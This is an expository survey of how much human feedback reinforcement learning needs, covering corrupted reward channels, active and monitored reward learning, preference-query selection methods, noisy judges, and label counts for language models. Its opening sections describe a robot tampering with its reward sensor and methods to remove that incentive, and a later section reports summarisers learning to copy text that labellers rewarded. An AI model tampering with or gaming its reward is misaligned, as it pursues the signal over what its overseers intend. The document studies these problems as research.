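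Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed this kind of problem mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed one, and the two differ in a corrupt state. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well, because different true rewards could produce the same observations. The robot can't rule out that the shower truly deserves the maximum reward and that the sensor is wrong when it bakes cakes.

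One of their results counts against the idea that treating a signal as evidence is enough. They considered an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. In the worst case, this agent can do as badly as one that simply maximises the observed reward, even when at most two states are corrupt and the environment is otherwise easy. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 at every step in the long run. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it stays in the state with the most promising observed reward, which may be false.

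The agent needs a second source of information about the reward in a state. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide one, because the agent learns about that reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward in another. The robot could stand in the kitchen, where its sensors work, and ask someone whether showering is a good idea.

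Suppose that at most one of two states is corrupt, and that in both states the agent receives the same feedback, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. This feedback must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent receives feedback about a state only while it is in that state. If it receives 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, one of these values could be wrong, so the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

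The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can get feedback on that state from somewhere known to be safe from corruption. Otherwise it needs feedback from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number that could be corrupt. If up to three could be corrupt, seven are enough, because at least four of them will give the correct reward. Everitt and colleagues concluded that semi-supervised reinforcement learning can realistically meet the first condition, since a supervisor can evaluate any situation once the agent is back in the lab.

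This supports Christiano's argument, but only for certain faults. The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets the feedback. That is true of a short-circuited sensor, but not of a supervisor who never looks under the rug and so gives the same wrong answer everywhere. Everitt and colleagues accept that such mistakes need a different analysis. The guarantee also allows for very slow learning. With ten states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, their bound on the learning time is about 21 billion steps, with feedback at every step.

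*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) later applied decoupling to deep reinforcement learning. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other. If the action it carries out interferes with the feedback, the false approval goes to an unrelated action, so tampering brings no advantage on average.

### Paying to see the reward

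In the active version of the problem, an agent has to decide when a label is worth its cost. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to pay a fixed cost c to see the reward. It receives the reward whether or not it pays, and it aims to maximise total reward minus total payments.

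The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines (called arms) with unknown average payouts. Regret is how much less the player earns than someone who knew the best arm from the start and never paid to see a reward. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret of a good algorithm grows like n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit and like n^(2/3) when the player has to pay to see rewards.

A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. If two arms differ by Δ in their average reward, it takes about 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit, each observation adds at most Δ to the regret, the loss from playing the worse arm, so telling the arms apart adds about 1/Δ. A player who doesn't tell them apart can lose nΔ. The hardest case is when these two losses are equal, at Δ = 1/n^(1/2), and the regret is then about n^(1/2). If every observation instead adds a fixed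 amount c to the regret, telling the arms apart adds about c/Δ², because c stays the same however similar the arms are. The hardest case is then Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), with a regret of about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

For a million rounds and a price of 1, the regret is about 10,000 instead of 1,000. The player pays to look in about 10,000 rounds, or 1% of them, and the percentage falls as the number of rounds grows.

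In a bandit problem where the player must pay to see rewards, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. A player who doesn't look in one round knows just as much in the next but has less time to use new information, so looking can't have become more worthwhile. The 2017 agents needed labels throughout training, but they kept reaching new situations, whereas a bandit's arms are all there from the start.

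It is difficult to decide when to stop paying for observations, because a single observation rarely changes which arm looks best. A player who considers only the next one will think it worthless and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues suggested estimating how many observations in a row it would take to change which arm looks best. The player keeps paying as long as the total cost of those observations is below some multiple of the expected loss from choosing an arm now. In simulations with prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best of the other rules, but it was more reliable across prices.

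Some rewards are never worth asking a human about, because knowing them can't affect any decision. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so an agent doesn't need to know the reward for being in it. Krueger and colleagues built a small Y-shaped environment in which an agent moves along a corridor and then chooses between two ends. Only the rewards at the two ends matter, and the algorithms that did best made a separate estimate of the value of knowing each reward. On a straight chain of ten states, the same algorithms asked too many questions and did worse than methods that chose a single number of queries to make for every state. When the penalty for each query was large, an agent that never asked did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues cautioned that these tests were not a rigorous evaluation.

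Schulze and Evans (2018) followed this up in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* by treating the agent's beliefs about the rewards as part of its situation. Before deciding whether to ask, the agent can then search through possible futures, including what it might learn from the answer.

### When nobody is watching

A fixed penalty for each request for feedback doesn't account for times when feedback is unavailable, as when a supervisor has gone home for the night or a sensor covers only half a room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a monitor to the usual mathematical model of an agent and its environment. The monitor either shows the agent its true reward or shows nothing. It has its own states, which the agent can sometimes change, for example by pressing a button or fetching a person.

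*Beyond Optimism* (2024) stresses that a hidden reward is different from a reward of zero. In a game where points are rare, the agent can see that most moves earn nothing. When the monitor is off, the agent can't see the rewards for its moves, which may be large and positive or large and negative.

An agent can learn the best policy if it sees every reward at least occasionally, but if some rewards are always hidden, it may never find out whether its policy is the best. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having the agent assume the worst about rewards it has never managed to see. Suppose one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to something the agent can never observe. After enough failed attempts to observe the third outcome, the agent takes the gold. The third path may lead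 to something worth more, but no agent could find that out.

If the agent assumed the worst about unseen rewards too early, it would never try to observe them. The algorithm therefore reserves some episodes for observing new rewards, and these episodes become rarer as training goes on. In the other episodes, it follows the best policy it knows, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.

In one test, the agent had to cross a small grid to a treasure chest with a reward of 1. It had to avoid a snake with a reward of −10 and some squares that also gave −10 but never showed it. The agent could press a button to switch on the monitor, but lost 0.2 for each step it was on. Even when the monitor showed the reward only 5% of the time, the agent learned to go to the chest and avoid the hidden dangers. The best earlier algorithm kept walking into them because it never revised its random first guess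 about their reward. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps. The new algorithm did better than the old one in 43 of 48 test problems and about equally well in the rest.

Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first limit on how long such an agent can perform poorly. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all, and they showed this dependence is essentially unavoidable. If the monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is twenty times as high. With twenty times the practice and a twentieth of the rewards visible, the agent observes the same number of rewards, so it has saved no feedback. The algorithm keeps a separate record for every state and action and can't use what it sees in one to estimate the rewards in another, which puts it in the same position as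 the estimate without a predictor.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaced the separate records with a neural network that predicts rewards. A simulated robot waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. The network learns from the observed rewards and can predict the hidden ones, and the robot learned a near-optimal policy even in some cases that are unsolvable with separate records. Treating hidden rewards as zero, or discarding the steps where they occurred, can give worse policies even with a neural network.

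The same ability to generalise can mislead the robot. If it has only earned rewards for watering ordinary plants, it may also water cacti in a corner that nobody monitors. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this risk by training several reward models and drawing N of them at a time. The agent learns from the average of the k models that rate its policy lowest. With N = 10, it is neutral about risk if k = 10 and learns only from the most pessimistic model if k = 1. The models' predictions tend to differ more for unfamiliar things, so the robot becomes careful where it has little evidence.

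### Robot arms and reasoning problems

Larger experiments suggest that an agent can learn well from a few human labels when a model predicts the rest. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used recordings of a simulated robot arm, only a small part of which people had labelled. They trained a reward model on the labels and unlabelled recordings, used it to score all the data, and then trained a policy on the scored data. The policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards, even though the reward model was imperfect. This setting is easier than the one Christiano described, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and gathers no new experience for people to judge.

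*TraPO* (2025) applied a version of this approach to language models learning from live practice, using reasoning problems of which only some came with known answers. Without any known answers, a model has to rely on its own signals of success and can become confident in wrong answers. A few labelled problems guard against this, and with 10% of the labelled data, performance came close to that of full supervision.

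Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a second language model to provide the easily obtained signal. It scored the first model's reasoning, which it could do for any number of problems without known answers. Combining these scores with checked answers on the labelled problems raised results on several reasoning tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. The checked answers made training on the second model's scores more stable, much as Christiano's rare evaluations were meant to keep the reward button reliable.

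In both experiments, though, a label is the answer to a question. Once someone has supplied the answer, a program can use it to check any number of attempts, including those of later models. Answering a tenth of the questions is therefore much less work than reading a tenth of everything a model writes.

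## Choosing what to ask and reusing the answers

Researchers in simulated robotics now get more from each comparison by choosing more carefully which clips to show people, and by making fuller use of the answers and of the agent's past experience. A two-legged robot can now learn to walk fairly well from 100 comparisons, whereas researchers in 2017 used 700 per task. However, most of these results come from synthetic labels.

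### Information gain and disagreement

Expected information gain measures, in bits, how much the learner can expect to learn from an answer. It is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right reward function.

Suppose that three reward models are equally likely to be right, and that each predicts a person's choice on two pairs of clips. On the first pair, all three give clip 1 a 50% chance. On the second, they give it 90%, 50% and 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each answer. The information gain from the first pair is zero, because the models make the same prediction and the answer can't favour one over another. On the second pair, the models' individual predictions have 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits of uncertainty, an average of 0.65, so the gain is 1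 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. If the person picks clip 1 from the second pair, the chances that each model is right change from a third each to 60%, 33% and 7%.

No program can do this calculation for every reward function that a neural network could represent. Most methods therefore choose the pairs on which a small ensemble of networks disagrees most, as in 2017. In the example, the variance of the predictions is 0 for the first pair and 0.11 for the second, so this rule correctly chooses the second. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) nevertheless calls the rule a crude approximation of the best possible information gain. Three networks are a small sample of the reward functions that fit the labels, and they may all make the same mistake. A rule that needs even less computation asks about the pairs whose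 average prediction is closest to 50%, but it can't distinguish the two pairs in the example.

Choosing by disagreement helped the agents of 2017 only a little, and later results depend on the task. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which presents a method that stores and reuses an agent's experience, found that both rules beat random choice on a four-legged robot but made no difference on simpler robots. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which presents a set of standard tests for learning from comparisons, also found an advantage on the four-legged robot. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

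### When the most uncertain question is useless

An answer can greatly improve the reward model and still not help the agent. Ideally, the program would choose the question whose answer would most improve the agent's behaviour. But that would require predicting how the agent would behave after each possible answer, which takes far too much computation.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a question can improve the reward model without helping the agent. PEBBLE picks its questions from a large pool of past episodes. Reward models' predictions tend to differ most in unfamiliar situations, which the agent may have stopped encountering long ago. If a robot has already learned to walk, the most uncertain pair might show two ways of falling that it no longer tries. The answer would make the reward model more accurate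 overall, but the robot would learn nothing about its current way of walking.

Hu and colleagues found that comparisons were more useful when the clips came from the agent's recent behaviour. They first tested an agent that had to cross a flat square to a goal and received only eight comparisons. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement mostly came from parts of the square that the agent no longer visited, and choosing clips from its latest runs worked much better. On three walking and running tasks, they then calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the clips in each question. The clips that PEBBLE chose were unlikely. Restricting the choice to recent episodes made the clips far more likely and considerably improved performance, with no other change to the method.

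Hu and colleagues' full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), reduces the pool from 100 episodes to the ten most recent on most tasks and picks clips from it at random. It needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement between reward models. Half of the experience the agent learns from is also recent, so the agent practises most where people have just given labels. When they instead took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole pool, hoping to find better behaviour elsewhere, performance fell.

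This doesn't explain why disagreement helped so little in 2017, because those agents learned only from fresh experience. Hu and colleagues note that queries for such agents are naturally about their current behaviour.

### Reusing experience and answers

PEBBLE made two main changes to the 2017 method. The first is a period of exploration before anyone gives a label. For 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in its memory. By the first question, the agent moves in varied and coherent ways, so the judge has something meaningful to compare.

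The second change is to keep old experience. The 2017 agents discarded theirs because the recorded rewards went out of date whenever the reward model changed. PEBBLE stores what the agent did and recalculates all the rewards after each change. A new comparison can therefore change the reward for anything the agent has done, and the agent can learn from the same experience again. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards greatly improved performance, and early exploration improved it further.

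On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward after receiving 1,400 synthetic labels. An updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward agent even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched the true-reward agent on six robot-arm tasks, but with larger budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 labels. At four seconds each, 25,000 comparisons would take a person about 28 hours.

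*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways to get more training data from the same answers, one of which is pseudo-labelling. The reward model predicts the answer for pairs that nobody has judged, and if it is more than 99% confident (99.9% on some tasks), the program treats the prediction as a real label. To pass the 99% threshold, the total predicted rewards of the two clips must differ by more than about 4.6. Pseudo-labels contain no new information from a person, but they push the reward model towards confident predictions on unjudged pairs, which often helps when labels are few.

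The other technique, cropping, takes a slightly shorter piece from each of two judged clips and keeps the original answer, on the assumption that a person would still prefer the same one. On one robot-arm task, SURF succeeded nearly 100% of the time after a few hundred comparisons, while PEBBLE succeeded about 50% of the time. QPA uses cropping more heavily, making 20 shorter pairs from each comparison, but it doesn't use pseudo-labels.

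Hu and colleagues ran all three methods on the same tasks with the same numbers of synthetic labels. The table shows some of the methods' average scores over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
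| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid robot, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid robot, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

On the walking task, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. On the running task, it did about as well with 600 as PEBBLE did with 1,000, so it needed between 40% and 60% of PEBBLE's labels on these tasks. But the humanoid hardly learned to stand with 5,000 labels under any of the methods, while QPA with 10,000 came close to the agent trained on the true reward, so a small shortage of labels near such a threshold can ruin the result.

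Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. QPA still had the highest average of the three methods in all 14 combinations of task and label count that Hu and colleagues reported. SURF did worse than PEBBLE in five of them, including both robot-arm tasks, so its advantage looks less dependable than in Park and colleagues' own results.

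Answers from earlier tasks can also help with new ones. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on data from a family of related tasks so that it could adapt quickly to a new one. The new task then needed only a handful of comparisons, few enough to train robot policies with real users. This saves the most labour when the earlier tasks have known reward functions, because a program can then label their data. If people had to label it, those labels should be counted too, though the effort is shared across every later task that uses the model.

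### Planning ahead and learning from recordings

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the agent seek out behaviour worth asking about, whereas the methods described so far choose questions from whatever the agent happened to do. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the results of many sequences of actions. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the surroundings and the long-term value. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. When the labels run out, it stops planning and follows the policy it has learned. When choosing questions, the program likewise favours pairs of clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty.

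On ten robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over the course of training. The same planner without the bonuses or the special choice of questions averaged 63%, and two methods without a planner averaged 61% and 62%. When Nabail and colleagues removed only the special choice of questions, UBP2's average fell to 69%. When they removed only the bonus for uncertainty about the reward, it stayed at nearly 76%.

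These averages favour agents that succeed early in training, so they mainly show that agents need less practice. Nabail and colleagues tested smaller label budgets on only two tasks, and the method remained effective on both.

Cercola and colleagues also found that it helps to consider both how good an option seems and how uncertain its result is. Their program compares the option it currently rates highest with a rival, which can be another strong option or the one whose result is hardest to predict. In 38 runs on a standard mathematical test function, the program needed the fewest comparisons when it weighted the two considerations equally.

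In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced the budget to ten comparisons per task. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, without any practice. The program trains several reward models and, for each one, a value function that estimates long-term reward. It then asks for a comparison of the two recordings whose estimated difference in value varies most between these functions.

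Suppose one value function gives two recordings values of 8 and 3, and another gives them 4 and 9. The first function puts the first recording ahead by 5 points, and the second puts it behind by 5. The program scores this pair at 10, the difference between the two margins. If the second function had given 4 and −1, both functions would put the first recording ahead by 5, and the score would be zero. The functions would still differ on each recording's value, but comparing the two recordings couldn't show which function was right.

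Yang and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on seven robot-arm tasks, keeping the rest of the method the same. The average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement about the reward, and 83 with questions chosen by disagreement about value. This fits Hu and colleagues' findings, because in both cases the useful questions are those that bear on what the agent should do.

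The agent can learn from the recordings as well as from the ten comparisons, since the recordings already contain some good behaviour. To check how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues trained agents on the same kind of data with a reward of zero at every step. On an object-pushing task, these agents scored 57.5, almost as much as the full method's 59.1. An older method that chose its ten questions by disagreement about the reward scored only 10.6, so a badly learned reward can be worse than a reward of zero. The comparisons clearly helped on other tasks, such as one where the robot had to sweep an object, which scored 29 with zero reward and 78.5 with the full method.

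### Tournaments and ratings

Swiss chess tournaments rank many players with few games by pairing players with similar scores in each round, so few results are easy to predict. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) adapted this method to human feedback in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. Their program prioritises pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item beats the other. This value is greatest when p is 50%.

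The tournament was tested on 100 simulated items with hidden values. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to give a more accurate ranking. This sevenfold reduction may not carry over to agents, because the 100 items stayed the same and an agent keeps producing new behaviour. The test also didn't train an agent on the rankings. Each round of the tournament depends on the results of the previous one, so people can't judge all the pairs in one sitting.

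Another way to save effort is to have people rate clips one at a time. A comparison requires a person to watch two clips and gives at most one bit, or half a bit per clip. Rating a single clip as bad, neutral or good can give up to 1.58 bits, more than three times as much per clip watched. Two methods that do equally well with 500 labels each can therefore require different amounts of effort, because people must watch twice as many clips to give 500 comparisons as to give 500 ratings.

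Ratings also imply many comparisons. If a person sorts 30 clips into three categories of ten, each clip ranks above every clip in a lower category, which gives 300 ordered pairs. These pairs are highly redundant, and the 30 ratings contain at most 48 bits in total. Thirty direct comparisons would contain at most 30 bits and require 60 clips.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, built a method called R4 on this idea. At each training step, the program draws one clip from each category and ranks the clips by their total predicted reward. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce the mean squared error between these ranks and the human ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

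R4 avoids some of the trouble that scores caused in 2017, because it uses only the order of a few broad categories and doesn't have to predict exact numbers. It also deals with rising standards, which Paul Christiano saw as a drawback of scores. Early in training, several categories cover poor behaviour. As the agent improves, the program merges them and adds new categories at the top.

On simulated robots, R4 did at least as well as earlier methods based on ratings or comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues also had people rate clips for two robot tasks. R4 beat an older rating method in this study, although the participants differed considerably from one another. The participants reported that the work was not mentally demanding. Both methods in the study learned from ratings, so it doesn't show whether real people teach an agent faster with ratings or with comparisons.

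### Judges who make mistakes

The programs that gave labels in the tests of PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and UBP2 always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues replaced this ideal judge with simulated people who have particular weaknesses:

- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One chooses partly at random, especially when the clips are close. If their total rewards differ by 1, it picks the worse clip 27% of the time.
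- One pays more attention to the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten would get about two-thirds of the weight.
- One declines to answer when both clips are poor.
- One calls a tie when the clips are nearly equal.

PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method were tested on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods coped well with judges who skipped questions or called ties, and on the four-legged robot such judges were more useful than the ideal judge. But both methods often did badly when the judge gave wrong answers, whether by mistake or by choosing partly at random.

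A 10% error rate is realistic, at the upper end of what Ibarz and colleagues found among their annotators. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time contains at most 0.53 bits of information, so even a learner that allowed perfectly for the errors would need nearly twice as many labels, and these methods don't allow for them perfectly. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model to be slightly less certain of each answer, but it didn't help. Pseudo-labels could add more errors, because a reward model that has learned from a wrong answer may repeat the mistake on pairs nobody has judged.

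Careful query selection may also make the judge's work harder. In *B-Pref*, the simulated judge that could call ties did so more often when the program chose pairs by uncertainty. The agents still learned more from these pairs than from random ones, but a simulated judge takes no longer over a hard comparison than an easy one. A person probably takes longer over hard comparisons and makes more mistakes, so counting the labels saved may overstate how much human time is saved.

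There is little evidence from real people. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues acted as the judges themselves and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. They used 200 comparisons to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg, and another 200 to teach a two-legged robot to walk naturally, when the standard reward function had led it to hop on one leg. The one-legged Hopper robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. This is the closest there is to a direct test of the savings with human judges, and it suggests an eighteenfold reduction. But the evidence consists of videos, so nobody has measured whether the two backflips were equally good.

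## How many comparisons language models need

A language model starts with an advantage over the robots and game-playing agents, because it has already learned to write through pretraining, which means predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. In 2019, researchers changed the style of a pretrained model with 5,000 comparisons, but by 2023 Meta had collected over a million to train a chatbot.

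### From 5,000 labels to a million

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The model continued an extract from a book for a sentence or so. People saw four continuations and picked the most cheerful or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. A choice among four can carry two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two, and the person has to read the extract only once.

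After training on 5,000 human choices, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 10,000 or 20,000 choices gave similar results, but quality fell with fewer than 5,000. Imitating an exact scoring rule took more choices. When a program that rated sentiment made the choices instead of people, a smaller model needed 20,000 to 60,000 of them to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores.

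Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues used 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels to train models that summarised Reddit posts and news articles. People preferred the 60,000-label models to the original model more than 90% of the time, but the benefit of extra labels is unclear. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model 79% of the time but lost to the 30,000-label model 60% of the time. Some of these differences may be luck, because training with human labels was expensive to repeat.

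The 60,000-label models had also learned to copy. The news model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Labellers had instructions to penalise mistakes but none about copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check. They preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but they liked the first three sentences of the article even more.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put more effort into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work, until labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. (The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.) People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. But the labelling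 took thousands of hours. Even at 2,000 hours, each of the 64,000 comparisons would have taken nearly two minutes on average, while people in 2017 took three to five seconds to compare two clips.

Companies then moved from single tasks to chatbots that answer questions on any subject. Anthropic's 2022 dataset for a helpful and harmless assistant contains about 170,000 comparisons, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). Anthropic also used judgements that people had already made for other reasons. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), it first trained its reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with users' votes as the signal. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

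| Year | What the model learned | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cheerful or descriptive style | 5,000 |
| 2019 | Summaries | 60,000 |
| 2020 | Summaries | about 64,000 |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | about 170,000 |
| 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 chatbot | over 1 million |

### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

GPT-2 could already write both cheerful and gloomy sentences before anyone gave it a label, so the labels only had to indicate which kind people wanted. Training made copying more common in the same way. The original model sometimes copied from the article, and people rewarded those summaries because they were accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of news articles from each model and found that 6 from the original model were accurate, compared with 29 from the trained model.

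The training also keeps the model close to the original by subtracting a penalty from the reward when its outputs become too different. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed about 6 nats for description and 10 for cheerfulness. Always picking the best of n samples from the original model produces a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. Very roughly, then, the model trained for description normally wrote what the original might write once in a thousand tries. The behaviour may have been less rare than that, because some of the divergence produced by reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't increase the reward.

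The reward model also has less to learn, because it starts as a copy of the language model with a new output layer and can already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text. The reward models of 2017 had to learn from scratch to recognise a ball or a leg.

Training on a small number of comparisons can also make a model worse. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three language models on human comparisons of summaries, using a method that needs no separate reward model. One of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, could already summarise fairly well, and an AI judge preferred its summaries to the reference ones 41% of the time. After training on 230 comparisons, this fell to 20%. It took about 6,000 comparisons to return to the starting level and 12,000 to reach 53%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small data set disturbs an existing skill before there is enough data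 to improve it. The other two models could barely summarise at the start, so they had little existing skill to disturb.

### Why the counts rose anyway

A chatbot must handle far more kinds of request than a model that makes sentences cheerful. A model learns little about explaining tax forms from labels on poems, so developers need labels on both.

Labels also become less informative as the model improves. In Meta's later batches, people said much more often that the two answers were about equally good, because both came from a better model. When a person has no real preference, the label is close to random. Even in Anthropic's 2022 data, people agreed with each other only 63% of the time. If every pair has one right answer and people make mistakes independently, 63% agreement means that each label is right about 75% of the time. Such a label carries at most 0.2 bits of information, a fifth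 of what a perfect label can carry.

Labels also go out of date as the model improves, so Meta collected them in weekly batches. For the part of Llama 3 that handles images, every week Meta updated the set of models that supplied the answers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

### What extra labels add

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's choices, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over three points. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points, about as much as tripling the number of comparisons, and required no extra human work.

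There may be a minimum number of comparisons below which labels are almost useless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model to label comparisons and trained smaller ones on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help, while four times as many comparisons helped a lot. The robots of 2017 learned from only 700 comparisons, but a chatbot's reward model has to score answers to every sort of instruction.

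The figure of 2,000 comparisons may not be a fixed limit. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models didn't get past this point with fewer comparisons. They noted that this result contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to their set-up.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on up to 300,000 labels from a much larger reward model, then had each small model pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. Starting from only 600 comparisons, the quality of the chosen answers rose smoothly, roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

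The curve has the same shape as a simple selection problem. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. More comparisons let the learner search through more answers, but the best answer improves more and more slowly. On this curve, going from 100,000 to a million comparisons adds about 80% as much improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but requires a hundred times as many extra labels.

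A plain logarithm fits the data almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the general pattern that each further step needs several times as many labels. The pattern held even when a third of the labels were wrong. But Aouad and colleagues didn't test it with human labels or by training a chatbot. They added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve shows the effect of more varied prompts as well as more labels.

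The variety of questions seems to matter a lot. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on maths solutions marked right or wrong. For the same amount of data, more questions helped more than more solutions per question, and the reward models kept improving as the number of questions grew.

Training the chatbot itself was more disappointing. Hou and colleagues had over 200,000 prompts for this training, but the chatbot's scores in maths and programming rose quickly and then hardly moved, even as the predicted reward kept rising. Larger chatbots also gained less from the same reward model. The average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a model with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 for one with 200 billion.

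The extra data here consisted of prompts that no human had judged, and training the language model on them doesn't improve the reward model. So this result isn't evidence against collecting more human feedback, though people sometimes cite it that way. Extra prompts can even be harmful. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance, probably because good prompts are scarce.

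Few recent measurements involve real people. One comes from *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a small language model for architectural design. Its developers retrained it on 1,500 to 9,000 examples of human feedback. The gains generally shrank as they added examples, but one of the largest came with the last 1,500, so it would have been easy to stop too early. The later examples also came from better versions of the model, which may have made them more useful.

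### Twenty thousand labels instead of 200,000

Most of these experiments collected labels first and trained afterwards, or alternated between the two in large batches. Asghari and colleagues obtained their tenfold saving by updating the models constantly and choosing which answers to compare.

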